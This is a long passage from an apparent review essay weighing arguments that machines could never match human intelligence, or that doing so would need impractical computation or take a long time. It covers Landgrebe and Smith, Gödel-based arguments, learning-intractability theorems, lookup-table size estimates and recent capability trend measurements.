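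Landgrebe and Smith's argument depends on non-stationarity, which means that the probabilities change with time. Human life surely has some of that, since languages change and new things happen, and Simon includes change over time in the list of features taken from their book. But non-stationarity comes in degrees, and a program doesn't have to fail when the distribution changes. A program that has learned the rule for addition from three-digit numbers will also add ten-digit numbers correctly, even though its training included none. Nothing guarantees that a program will cope with a given change, but that doesn't prove it will fail, and people who learn from the past have no guarantee either.

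Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain, unlike a computer, can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. They are strict materialists, so they accept that at least one physical system copes with a changing world even though nobody has a mathematical model of it. They still have to explain why a computer program could not also cope without such a model.

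### Whether a machine would have to copy a brain

Saba (2022), reviewing Landgrebe and Smith's *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, called it "perhaps the strongest argument ever made against strong AI". Other reviewers doubted that human-level performance requires what Landgrebe and Smith say it does.

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, quotes Landgrebe and Smith's premise that the only way to engineer artificial general intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software. A machine simulates someone's behaviour if it produces the same outputs by any method, and emulates it if it also produces them in the same way. Most AI researchers, he says, need only simulation. Even that may be more than the task requires, because people differ in ability and a machine only has to get within the human range. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving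 cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Rapaport replies that human drivers aren't that reliable, and that what matters is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents.

Simon makes a related distinction between copying one particular system and building another of the same type. No model can predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but researchers can build models that behave as hurricanes in general do. Similarly, it may be possible to build something with human-level intelligence even if no one can copy a particular person's brain accurately enough to predict what that person will do. A Turing test requires only human-level intelligence. If a judge asks for a poem about rain, the machine can write any poem that a person might have written.

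Landgrebe and Smith also argue that people cope with complex systems such as the weather, and that a machine could do so only with adequate models of them. Simon replies that people deal with hurricanes largely by using imperfect computer models. Simon argues that if this counts as coping, imperfect models are enough, and if it doesn't, people can't cope either, so a machine that can't cope is no worse than they are.

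A defender could instead make the weaker claim that a machine must be as complex as a brain, even if it doesn't copy one. Simon sees no clear reason why a digital system could not be that complex. He points out that training a neural network is itself non-ergodic, because it often gets stuck in one region of possible settings and never visits the others. If no digital system is complex enough, he adds, there are programmable assemblies of living nerve cells. These wouldn't show that computers can match people, but they are arguably machines, and the Impossibility claim is about machines "however built".

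Simon is also unsure that a healthy brain has all seven features, since researchers still debate how much chaos it contains. But he does not dismiss the book, and he agrees with it about the limits of the AI systems of his day.

### Universal approximation and the simulation of physics

Landgrebe and Smith answer two theoretical objections, both of which start from the idea that some program must exist that does what people do.

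The first concerns neural networks, programs that pass numbers through layers of simple connected units. A network with one hidden layer computes

g(x) = C · σ(Ax + b),

where x is the list of inputs, A, b and C are adjustable numbers, and σ is a fixed function that acts on each unit. According to the universal approximation theorem, if σ is continuous and not a polynomial, then for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region, and any margin of error above zero, some such network stays within that margin of f across the whole region. So if intelligent behaviour is a function from what people perceive to what they do, some network comes as close to it as anyone likes.

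Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem shows only that the network exists, and they argue that training on finite data may never find it. They add that the theorem covers fixed functions on bounded regions, but that the world is open and changing, and there may be no stable function to approximate.

Their point about training is correct and important, especially because the theorem sets no limit on how many units the network may need. Their other points have less force when the question is whether a machine can pass a stated test. A typed conversation of limited length has only finitely many possible transcripts, so a function that gives a good reply at every stage does exist, such as Block's lookup table. The language may change over decades, but it hardly changes during the test.

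The other objection comes from physics. The Church-Turing thesis is that a Turing machine, an idealised computer, can compute anything a person can compute by following a mechanical procedure. The physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger principle about nature, now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. It states that a universal computing machine, operating by finite means, can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system. Turing machines do not strictly satisfy the principle for quantum systems, so Deutsch introduced the universal quantum computer, which can satisfy it. If the brain is a finitely realisable physical system, then by this principle a computer could simulate it. Chalmers's emulation argument requires only an approximate copy of the brain's behaviour.

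Landgrebe and Smith have three replies.

- The principle is a conjecture that nobody has proved.
- To simulate a brain this way, one would need the equations and the starting state for about 10^26 interacting particles and for the environment around them. Nobody has the equations or could measure the starting state.
- Even an exact simulation would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system, and would not be able to predict an open environment.

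The principle is unproved, which leaves open whether simulation is possible but doesn't show that it is impossible. The reply about a single history also doesn't settle whether a machine could perform as well as a person, because a person's life is a single history too. A simulated brain could pass the test by reading the judge's messages and answering as a person would, without predicting anything about the wider world. The case therefore depends mostly on the missing equations and measurements.

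### What follows if the dynamics are computable

In that reply, Landgrebe and Smith claim only that nobody can obtain the models, parameters and initial conditions of a complex system, not that its dynamics would be uncomputable if they were known. If the dynamics are computable, there is a program that would do what a brain does on a large enough computer, and machines' scores need not have a ceiling below the human level. In their view, nobody can find that program. The program is also the ingredient on Turing's list that growth in hardware does not supply.

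A problem of this kind is impossible to solve in principle only if no search by people or machines could ever succeed. Landgrebe and Smith do not prove this. They say they do not think the human mind can create the necessary mathematics, alone or with the help of optimisation, and they describe the models as unobtainable in practice. Rapaport had already objected that the first edition showed the task to be practically impossible with current techniques, not logically impossible. He quotes its statement that complex systems do not meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model", and notes that the argument also needs the premise that no other types are possible.

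According to the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), the two men thought that overcoming the barriers would take a bigger revolution in mathematics than calculus. "We are not holding our breath," Smith said. Such a revolution may never come, but an obstacle that a discovery would remove is a practical delay rather than an impossibility in principle, even if it lasts for centuries.

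Computing power also matters more than Landgrebe and Smith allow. In machine learning, the computer searches for a model, and a faster computer can try larger models on more data. Landgrebe and Smith accept that this produces huge implicit models, but they regard these as partial. Their best answer is probably that no computer can learn from data that do not exist. They argue that no training data could ever become available for practical intelligence, a capability that works below the level of consciousness. A typed conversation could test that capability only as far as people can put it into words.

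### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The logician Kurt Gödel published his incompleteness theorems in 1931. They concern formal systems, which consist of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its denial. For any consistent system that contains enough arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a true sentence that the system cannot prove. Roughly, the sentence states that the system does not prove it.

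Lucas argued in 1961 that minds are not machines because, for any consistent machine that can do simple arithmetic, there is a formula that the machine cannot prove but that people can see to be true. As with Turing's unanswerable questions, more memory and speed would not help.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy turns this into an argument about the Turing test. It uses the term "Lucas-Penrose constraint" for the inability to prove some of the truths that one can express.

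- G1. Let C be a digital computer.
- G2. C is subject to the constraint, so there is a question q that C cannot answer.
- G3. If something is not subject to the constraint, there are no questions that it cannot answer.
- G4. The human intellect is not subject to the constraint.
- G5. So there are no questions that the human intellect cannot answer.
- G6. So people can answer q.
- G7. By asking q, a person could find out whether a computer or a human being is replying.
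- G8. So C may fail the Turing test.

Turing's short reply was aimed at G4. The argument asserts that people are free from such a limit, but it is not clear that they are. The encyclopedia adds that G3 can be challenged, because someone who escaped this limit could still be unable to answer a question for other reasons, such as a lack of time. G7 also has a practical problem, because working out q requires detailed knowledge of the machine's program, which the judge in a Turing test does not have. Turing also observed that beating one machine this way does not beat all machines at once. Another machine could have the answer to q built in, though it would have its own unanswerable question.

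The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* describes a wide consensus that such arguments fail. The standard objection, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1960, is that Gödel's theorem shows only that a system's Gödel sentence is true if the system is consistent. To see that the sentence is true, a person must first see that the system is consistent, and people cannot always do that reliably, even for systems they devised themselves. In 1932 the logician Alonzo Church suggested to Gödel that the theorems would not apply to a system Church had devised, but two other logicians later proved that system inconsistent.

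Penrose tried to get around this with a later version, which Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes in summary. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my powers of reasoning. I know that I am sound, meaning that I prove only what is true, so F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ cannot prove that sentence, so F does not capture all my powers of reasoning.

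The weak point in the argument is the premise "I know that I am sound", which few people could honestly say of all their reasoning. Without that premise, the argument supports something closer to the philosopher Paul Benacerraf's conclusion that I may be a Turing machine but cannot find out which one.

Gödel himself more carefully concluded that either the mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or there are absolutely unsolvable problems about whole-number solutions to equations. As Koellner emphasises, he did not argue that his theorems imply that the mind cannot be mechanised. He believed the first option because he thought that reason would be irrational if it posed questions it could never answer, but that is a philosophical conviction that his theorems do not prove.

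The argument also applies only to consistent machines. *Are people smarter than machines?* (Maguire, Moser and Maguire, 2020) quotes Turing's 1948 remark that freedom from mistakes "is not a requirement for intelligence". A machine that matches people may contradict itself about as often as they do, and Gödel's theorem does not limit what an inconsistent machine can assert.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

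Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) use Gödel's method to prove a narrower result in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*. They define three properties for systems that may answer a question or abstain.

- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a false answer.
- A group of people *trusts* it if every one of them assumes that it is accurate.
- It has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

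They prove that no system has all three properties. The proof uses the task of deciding whether a computer program always finishes. Let A be the system, and let G be a program that runs A on the question of whether G itself always finishes. If A outputs yes, G loops forever. If A outputs anything else or abstains, G stops at once.

If A answered that G always finishes, G would loop for ever and A would be wrong. An accurate A therefore never gives that answer, so G stops at once and does always finish. Anyone who trusts A can use this reasoning to prove that G finishes, but A can never give that answer. This short version assumes that A always finishes and makes no random choices, and Panigrahy and Sharan remove both assumptions with a longer construction. Retraining A to handle G does not help, because one can build a new G for the retrained system.

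People can be in A's position too. Suppose someone asks Alice, "Will you answer no to this question?" She is wrong whether she says yes or no. If she keeps silent, any bystander can correctly say that she did not answer no. The bystander need not be cleverer than Alice, and has the advantage only because the question is about her.

The role of trust is similarly odd. Unless someone assumes that A is accurate, nobody can complete the proof about G, and the theorem no longer shows that A falls short. Under these definitions, a system could lose its human-level reasoning because people came to trust it, with no change in its program.

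The theorem does not rule out a human-level system that sometimes errs, or one that never errs but that people do not trust. Panigrahy and Sharan say that they do not aim to separate human reasoning from every AI system, and that a system subject to their limit could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. One version of the theorem relaxes the accuracy requirement by letting the system A give probabilities that are off by up to 0.25. If A always finishes, there is still a program that provably halts with a probability of at least 0.99 and on which A always abstains. But a machine could match people without being even this accurate, since people make plenty of false claims themselves.

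Computing power does matter in one of their results. For any number of steps T, there is a route-finding problem on a network of size T with a short proof that no route exists. An accurate, trusted system must abstain from answering it unless the system runs for nearly T steps. Faster hardware may bring any one of these problems within reach, but there will always be larger ones beyond it.

### Certifying a machine and building one

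Some impossibility results concern whether anyone could recognise a machine with general intelligence. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, the probability of encountering each task, a way of scoring and a budget of resources, and argues that no computable procedure can correctly determine from the description of any machine whether it meets the definition. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do.

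To apply Rice's theorem, Majumdar has to assume that at least one machine meets the definition and at least one does not. His result therefore cannot be evidence that no machine meets it. The result also doesn't rule out giving a particular machine a test with a fixed list of questions and a time limit, and counting its correct answers.

Maguire and colleagues prove that no finite test of this kind can establish that a machine will go on performing well. Suppose an observer puts any finite number of questions to a black box and decides that it computes a certain function. Another box could give the same answers to all those questions and a wrong answer to one the observer did not ask. The same limit applies to testing a person known only through typed answers.

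Their result also undercuts the use of Gödel's theorem to argue that no machine could pass the test. They point out that a computable process can mimic an uncomputable one for any finite length of time. Even if Lucas and Penrose were right that the mind does something no computer can do, some program would give the same answers as a person throughout any finite test. That program might be far too large to build, as the lookup table is, but that would be a limit on resources.

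### What would count against each argument

| Argument | What it forbids | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Landgrebe and Smith | A program that handles new situations as well as people do | A program that matches people over a long series of fresh tests |
| Lucas and Penrose | A consistent machine that can establish every arithmetical truth that people can | A formal system whose consistency people cannot settle. A machine that passes a Turing test would not refute it |
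| Panigrahy and Sharan | A system that is accurate, trusted and human-level in their senses | Only an error in the proof. An apparent exception must lack one of the three properties |
| Majumdar | A procedure that correctly sorts all machines into those that meet his definition and those that do not | Only an error in the proof or its assumptions |

Landgrebe and Smith's argument is the most open to empirical testing, and they propose a test. They distrust existing benchmarks, partly because test questions leak into training data. They want evaluations to use non-ergodic data that developers hold back from training, renew continually and cannot optimise for. They predict that machines will fail because, in their view, machines cannot cope with sequences of tokens (words or parts of words) that are not in their training data.

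Taken literally, the prediction is already false. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^94 possible sequences of 20 tokens, so almost any message of that length that isn't a stock phrase is new to a language model, and models often reply to such messages sensibly. Landgrebe and Smith grant that models show measurable, if more modest, performance on tests that resist contamination. They must therefore be predicting that machines will stay below people when the situation is new in kind. To check this, someone has to define what counts as new and give people the same test. Here too the rules have to be settled in advance, or a defender could respond to any success by saying that the developers must have found a way to optimise for the test.

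## The case that the computation needed is too large for any machine

A machine that matches people might be consistent with logic and the laws of nature, yet need more time, memory or data than anyone could ever supply. People who take this view can agree with Chalmers that the brain is a machine. They can also accept that computing power grows exponentially, because some of these requirements grow exponentially too.

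### A table of every reply

Block's lookup table stores a reply to everything a judge could type at every stage of a conversation. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, calculated its size. If the judge can type 500 characters a turn from a set of 95, there are 95^500 ≈ 7.3 × 10^988 possible messages. Nearly all of them are gibberish, so McDermott limited the judge to 85 words, most of them from a list of the 10,000 most common, plus a little punctuation. That still leaves about 3.3 × 10^367 messages. The table needs an entry for each possible first message, and then an entry for each possible second message after each first one, so with m possible messages and k exchanges it has about m^k entries.

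For 50 exchanges, McDermott's draft gives about 10^17,500 entries, though his own figures multiply out to nearly 10^18,400. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a larger figure, 10^22,278. The differences hardly matter when growth is counted in doublings, because it takes only log₂ N doublings to get from one to N.

| Quantity | Size | Doublings from one | Years, at one doubling every two years |
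|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms in the observable universe | 10^80 | 266 | 532 |
| Smallest meaningful volumes (cubic Planck lengths) in the observable universe | 2 × 10^185 | 616 | 1,232 |
| Messages the judge could send in one turn | 3.3 × 10^367 | 1,221 | 2,442 |
| Table for 50 exchanges, McDermott's draft | 10^17,500 | about 58,000 | about 116,000 |
| Table for 50 exchanges, larger figure | 10^22278 | about 74,000 | about 148,000 |

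The number of atoms comes from *What is Intelligence?*, a University of Salzburg lecture on computing. If each atom could store one entry, storage that began at a single entry and doubled every two years would use up every atom in the observable universe after 532 years, with more than 73,000 doublings still needed. On the larger figure, each extra exchange of one message and one reply takes about 1,480 doublings, or nearly 3,000 years at that rate.

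But the table is only one way to produce the replies. A program that works out each reply as it goes doesn't need to store one for every point a conversation could reach. Recording which of the 10^22278 points it has reached takes about 74,000 binary digits, or roughly nine kilobytes, so even a small memory can tell them apart.

McDermott gives an example of how an ordinary program can be smaller than the table. Suppose a judge says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks for the name. The table needs a separate branch for every possible name, while an ordinary program stores the name in one place and needs only one branch. He adds that nobody has shown how to shrink the table significantly without doing serious research on language and knowledge. However, people hold conversations of 50 exchanges every day, so at least one physical system, the human brain, can do it with modest resources.

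### A theorem about learning from examples

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that a program that does what people do might be too hard to find, even if it were small and fast. They assume for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation, and so that a suitable program exists. They try to prove that no feasible amount of computing would let anyone find it by learning from examples of human behaviour.

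The proof uses the standard distinction between tractable and intractable problems. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n³. For n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem is tractable, though nobody has proved it.

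Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s, written as a string of n binary digits, with something a person might do in it. The data contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. For each situation there is a set B_s of human-like behaviours within the set B of all possible behaviours. She must find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

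Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the chance that a behaviour picked at random is human-like, so A only has to beat chance by ε(n). That margin can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If the margin is 1/n² and n is 100, a program that chooses between two behaviours, one of them human-like, needs to be right only 50.01 per cent of the time. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, but her chance of success must also shrink no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

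The proof links AI-by-Learning to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had proved intractable. The solver receives examples that pair a string x with a single digit y, and must decide whether some efficient program of at most a given size predicts y from x perfectly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than chance. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. The proof shows that anyone who could solve AI-by-Learning quickly could also solve this puzzle quickly.

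1. Assume that a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Give it the puzzle's examples, treating each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh examples.
4. Repeat this enough times to make bad luck unlikely, and keep the best program.
5. If that program beats chance by a clear margin, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

The method will very probably find a program that beats chance if a perfect program exists, and it cannot find one if no perfect program exists. Testing whether a program beats chance is also feasible. If the margin over chance is 0.01 percentage points, about 100 million fresh examples make that margin twice the usual random error, and the number of examples needed grows only as a power of n. The procedure would therefore solve an intractable puzzle quickly, so the fast method in step 1 cannot exist.

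If AI-by-Learning took 2^n steps, faster hardware would help very little. Each doubling of computing power would add one binary digit to the longest situation a learner could handle, so twenty years of thousandfold growth under Moore's law would add ten digits. Encoding a 500-character message takes about 3,300 digits.

Van Rooij and colleagues regard their result as a lower limit on the difficulty of the real task, because real engineers have worse data than Dr. Ingenia. They call any AI system built in the next few decades a "decoy", which may impress people but will behave differently from them in exponentially many situations. They say the same about machines built to match single human capacities such as language or reasoning. Building the mind piece by piece would not help either, because engineers who could make all the pieces and join them quickly would have a fast method for building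 the whole.

### Guerzhoy's objection

The theorem applies to human beings only if D is the distribution of human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the proof lets D be almost anything. In step 2, the learning method receives examples from an arbitrary puzzle. A method that learns human behaviour well might fail on that puzzle. The procedure then doesn't solve the puzzle, and no contradiction follows. For the proof to work, the method must be able to learn from any D that a fast process can generate. Computer scientists already knew that, on the usual assumptions, no fast method can do that.

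Guerzhoy supports the objection by replacing "human-level AI" in the proof with "sorting the pictures in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics does not change, so the proof would show that learning to sort them is intractable too, but programs learned to do it in 2012. A similar substitution would also show that no program can feasibly learn to tell dark pictures from light ones.

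The low standard in AI-by-Learning shows the same gap. Suppose the situations are messages in a typed chat and the behaviours are strings of 500 characters. Nearly all such strings are gibberish, so a random one has almost no chance of being a human-like reply. A program that answers every message with "I'm not sure what you mean" does far better than that. It meets the formal condition for ordinary chat, and finding it takes no learning, though it is obviously no match for a person. Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing AI systems fall short of even this low standard, which can't be right for ordinary chat. If the formal problem is this easy there, the theorem's difficulty must come from other distributions.

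A defender could reply that human behaviour is nearly arbitrary. Van Rooij and colleagues stress that people can bring any belief to bear on any new problem, and people can follow instructions for all sorts of calculations. If someone applies a cryptographic hash function, a rule that scrambles its input beyond recognition, a learner probably couldn't predict the outputs from examples. Guerzhoy answers that people have little working memory and do such calculations on paper. The task may become much easier if the training data include the written steps, because the learner needs them. He also points out that most algorithms people carry out probably already exist as computer code, which a learner could study.

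Guerzhoy says nobody has proved whether learning human behaviour is tractable, and that a proof of intractability would first need a precise definition of human-like behaviour. The proof would also have to account for inductive biases, the built-in preferences that make a learning program quicker to find some patterns than others. For example, the programs that first did well on ImageNet had biases that suit natural images. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem, has since published his reply.

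### Hard in general and hard in the case at hand

Guerzhoy compares the theorem to a claim about satisfiability, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. No known method is fast on every formula. But if the formula is a list of conditions that each mention at most two variables, a simple method always settles the question quickly. The general result therefore isn't enough to show that a particular formula is hard, and one must look at the formula itself.

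On the usual assumptions, the theorem shows that every fast learner fails on some distribution, which may differ from one learner to the next. The intractability view needs the stronger claim that they all fail on the same one, the distribution of human behaviour. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but it gives little reason to believe it.

Results like this also describe how the computation required grows as n increases without limit, whereas a stated test has a fixed length. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes too far in claiming that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI. Encryption works because some problems are hard at ordinary sizes and for nearly every key, not just in the worst case. Human conversation would be very hard to learn if it were like a cipher. But a cipher's designers try to remove every pattern, while conversation is full of patterns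 that people rely on to understand one another.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that human thought faces an intractable task. When something changes, a thinker has to work out which of its beliefs the change affects, and no fast method does this in general. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, notes that Fodor does not claim people always solve this problem exactly. If people rely on shortcuts that sometimes fail, a machine could do the same.

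Guerzhoy also argues from evolution, as Chalmers does. Evolution produced creatures that use human language. If producing them is intractable, then either the supposedly hard problems are easy after all or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This doesn't directly refute van Rooij and colleagues, because evolution did not learn from examples of human behaviour, and it ran for billions of years across a whole planet.

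Children are a closer parallel. A child learns to talk and behave like other people from a few years of imperfect examples. Either the right starting point makes the task tractable, or the child inherits so much that little remains to be learned. In both cases the starting point matters a great deal, and the theorem doesn't show that engineers can't find a good one. Finding one might still take them a very long time, but that would be a practical delay.

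### French's rating questions

The cognitive scientist Robert French argued in 1990 that a judge could always identify a machine by asking what he called subcognitive questions, which draw on associations that people have without knowing how they acquired them. A judge might ask how good "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal, or how well dry leaves would serve as a hiding place. The judge puts the questions to a sample of people before the test, then sees which of the two contestants, the person or the machine, gives the more typical answers. French thought that a machine would need to have lived in the world as people do to give the answers they give.

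French meant this as a criticism of the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites him when discussing the objection that the test is chauvinistic, since an intelligent being might be unable to hold a conversation with us. But the Impossibility claim is about performance, so it would gain support if French were right that the questions always distinguish machines from people.

A machine could easily store ratings for every pair of common words. With 10,000 words there are 10^8 questions of the form "rate X as a Y", and at one byte each the answers would fill 100 megabytes. Invented names and longer questions would soon make a complete list too large to store, but a program could work out its ratings from the sounds and uses of words, as people presumably do. A learning machine could pick up many of the associations from text, because people who have lived in the world wrote it. Whether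 text carries enough of them is an empirical question, but French's argument gives no reason to think that computing them would take too much computing power.

Whether a judge can always detect the machine also depends on the length of the test, because people disagree with one another. Suppose that individual ratings on a ten-point scale vary around the average with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that the machine imitates this variation but adds errors of its own. If its errors also have a standard deviation of 2 points, the variance of its ratings is 8 instead of 4, and after about eight questions the excess is twice the usual random error. If its errors have a standard deviation of half a point, the variance is 4.25, and the judge needs about 2,000 questions to find an equally clear excess. These numbers are invented, but they show how a machine with slightly wrong associations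 could pass any test of ordinary length.

### Turing's Wager

Turing thought it was hopeless to try to learn how some programmes work from their behaviour alone. Some people argued that human beings can't be machines because nobody can find rules that determine everything humans do. Turing answered that failing to find such rules doesn't show that none exist. He had put a programme on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies, even in a thousand years, to predict its answer to a number they had not tried. This claim is now called Turing's Wager.

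At one reply every two seconds, a thousand years yields about 1.6 × 10^10 replies, fewer than two for every million possible inputs. If a unit of storage is one binary digit, there are 2^1000 possible programmes. Each sixteen-figure reply can carry about 53 binary digits of information, so nineteen replies could be enough to single out the right programme. The main difficulty is that finding it would require a search through about 10^301 candidates, unless the replies contain a pattern that narrows the search.

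A brain is far more complicated than Turing's programme, so its rules are probably harder to infer from behaviour alone. Rich, de Haan, Wareham and van Rooij make a modern version of this argument, described in Against Professional Philosophy's *intractability in cognitive science further problems for mechanism* (2025). They argue that inferring the mental processes behind people's behaviour would not be straightforward even with complete and error-free observations.

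This is less of an obstacle to copying a brain than it may seem, because the person copying it can look inside. Anyone who read the 1,000 units of storage in Turing's machine could predict every reply. Chalmers's emulation argument likewise relies on the brain's internal structure. Reading that structure in enough detail may be extremely hard, and Landgrebe and Smith doubt that anyone could turn it into an adequate model, but the Wager concerns only observers who see nothing but the replies.

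Rapaport's distinction between simulating and emulating also implies that a machine doesn't need the brain's own rules to pass a test. Van Rooij and colleagues point out that many different methods sort a list into the same order, so the sorted list doesn't reveal which method produced it. That is a serious problem for a scientist who wants to know how the mind works, but it helps an engineer. Turing saw no conflict between his Wager and his belief that machines would play the imitation game well. He expected the teacher of a learning machine would often know very little about what was going on inside it.

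## The case that human-level machines are possible but could be long delayed

Someone can expect machines to match people eventually and still deny that growth in computing power determines when they will. Jim Gray, who won the 1998 Turing Award for his work on databases, held this view. In *What Next?* (Gray, 1999), he predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test within fifty years, because computers were nearing the storage and computing power of simple brains. He also wrote that the software and databases of the day were not on track to pass the test within ten years.

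Gray estimated that the brain performs about 10^14 operations per second, thirty times more than the largest computer of 1999. He reported that computer performance for a given price was doubling every year. At that rate, the largest computers would match the brain around 2004, and personal computers, then a million times slower than a brain, would do so around 2019. Gray accepted these figures but did not expect a machine to pass the Turing test by 2009, and he concluded that "we are missing something very fundamental".

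Gray judged Turing's forecast accurate about hardware, since a typical computer of 1999 had the storage Turing had specified, but too optimistic about intelligence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, judges at the end of the twentieth century could still easily detect the programs entered for the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test competition.

Turing gave different dates for different tests. His 1950 forecast of about 2000 was for the five-minute test. When the mathematician Max Newman asked him in a 1952 BBC discussion about a contest with no questions barred, Turing answered "at least 100 years", which means 2052 or later. Hardware prospects had not worsened between 1950 and 1952, so the harder test probably accounts for most of the difference.

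### The first-step objection

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel worked on machine translation in the 1950s and came to distrust its early successes. He argued that getting from no translation to a crude one is a much smaller step than getting from a crude one to a good one. Dreyfus extended this objection to AI in general, arguing that if early programs solve easy problems by methods that cannot solve hard ones, improving those programs will not lead to human-level performance. He liked his brother Stuart's analogy, in which someone claims that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

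The comparison supports the case for a long delay, because nobody watching the monkey could have predicted when someone would invent the rocket. But people did eventually reach the moon in rockets, so the comparison does not support the Impossibility claim.

In 1960 Bar-Hillel went further, claiming that no imaginable program could work out that "pen" means a child's playpen in the sentence "The box was in the pen", because doing so takes knowledge of how big boxes and pens are. He was right that the translation methods of the 1950s would not solve the problem, but wrong to rule out every other method, since language models now handle such sentences easily.

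One can answer the objection by measuring progress against the goal. A monkey at the top of a 30-metre tree has covered less than a ten-millionth of the distance to the moon, which would not impress anyone who knew that distance. Climbing fast would not get the monkey there either, because even the tallest trees are less than 120 metres high.

The computer scientist Tim Dettmers and his colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI used a more practical check. They wanted to train small language models to fix bugs in software, and needed easier practice tasks that would lead towards that goal. To choose them, they tested several models on both a practice task and the real one, then calculated the correlation between the scores (Dettmers, 2026, *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*). The best practice task gave a model a summary of one function, a named piece of code, and had it find that function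 in a large program. Scores on this task had a correlation close to 1 with success at fixing bugs.

This check works only if some models already succeed at the goal to some degree. In 1965 every program would have failed a serious test of conversation, so there was nothing to correlate, and Dreyfus's objection was hard to answer. The objection is weaker now for tasks on which scores have risen a lot, though a correlation among present models may not hold for better ones.

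A score near zero can also make a program look further from the goal than it is. One of Dettmers's small models solved almost none of the problems in SWE-bench, a collection of real reports of software faults. It kept miscopying the names of functions, and a tool that matched its attempts to the nearest real name raised its score to 7 per cent. Ensuring that it closed its commands properly raised the score to 14 per cent, and further repairs raised it to 24 per cent, close to the 25 per cent scored by the much larger GPT-4o. None of these repairs required a larger model or a faster computer.

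### What researchers have measured

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes skilled people. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. A later correction cut the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, equivalent to about a month's progress at the faster rate.

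In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. It warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

One could still extrapolate the trend from 16 hours to a working year of about 2,000 hours, which is seven doublings away. That would take 1.7 years at the faster rate and 3.7 at the slower one, and neither is a long delay. For tasks like METR's, which are mostly software work, anyone who makes the first-step objection now has to explain why a trend that has held for tasks lasting minutes and hours would fail for tasks lasting weeks or months. But succeeding half the time may be well short of what a skilled person manages, and the extrapolation assumes that whatever has driven the trend will continue.

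Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, combines scores from many tests into its Capabilities Index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, one of its reports, gives GPT-4 125.8 points and GPT-5 150. Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives OpenAI's model of that name 167. The best score has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024, faster than before. The index ranks models against one another, so it can show a slowdown but not, by itself, how far away the human level is.

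The computing power that a given sum buys has grown less regularly. Gray gives three rates of growth up to 1999, and AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* gives another for the years up to early 2017.

| Period | Doubling time | Time for a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1890–1960 | 7 years | 140 years |
| 1955–1985 | 2.3 years | 46 years |
| 1985–1999 | 1 year | 20 years |
| Up to early 2017 | 3.7 years | 74 years |

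Gray and AI Impacts measure price and performance differently, so the last row is only roughly comparable with the others. Still, someone extending the 1999 trend would have expected a millionfold gain by 2019, while at the later rate it would arrive in 2073, about half a century later. Premise 1 of the argument from computing power remained true despite this delay, because growth continued at both rates.

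### How much of the progress comes from hardware

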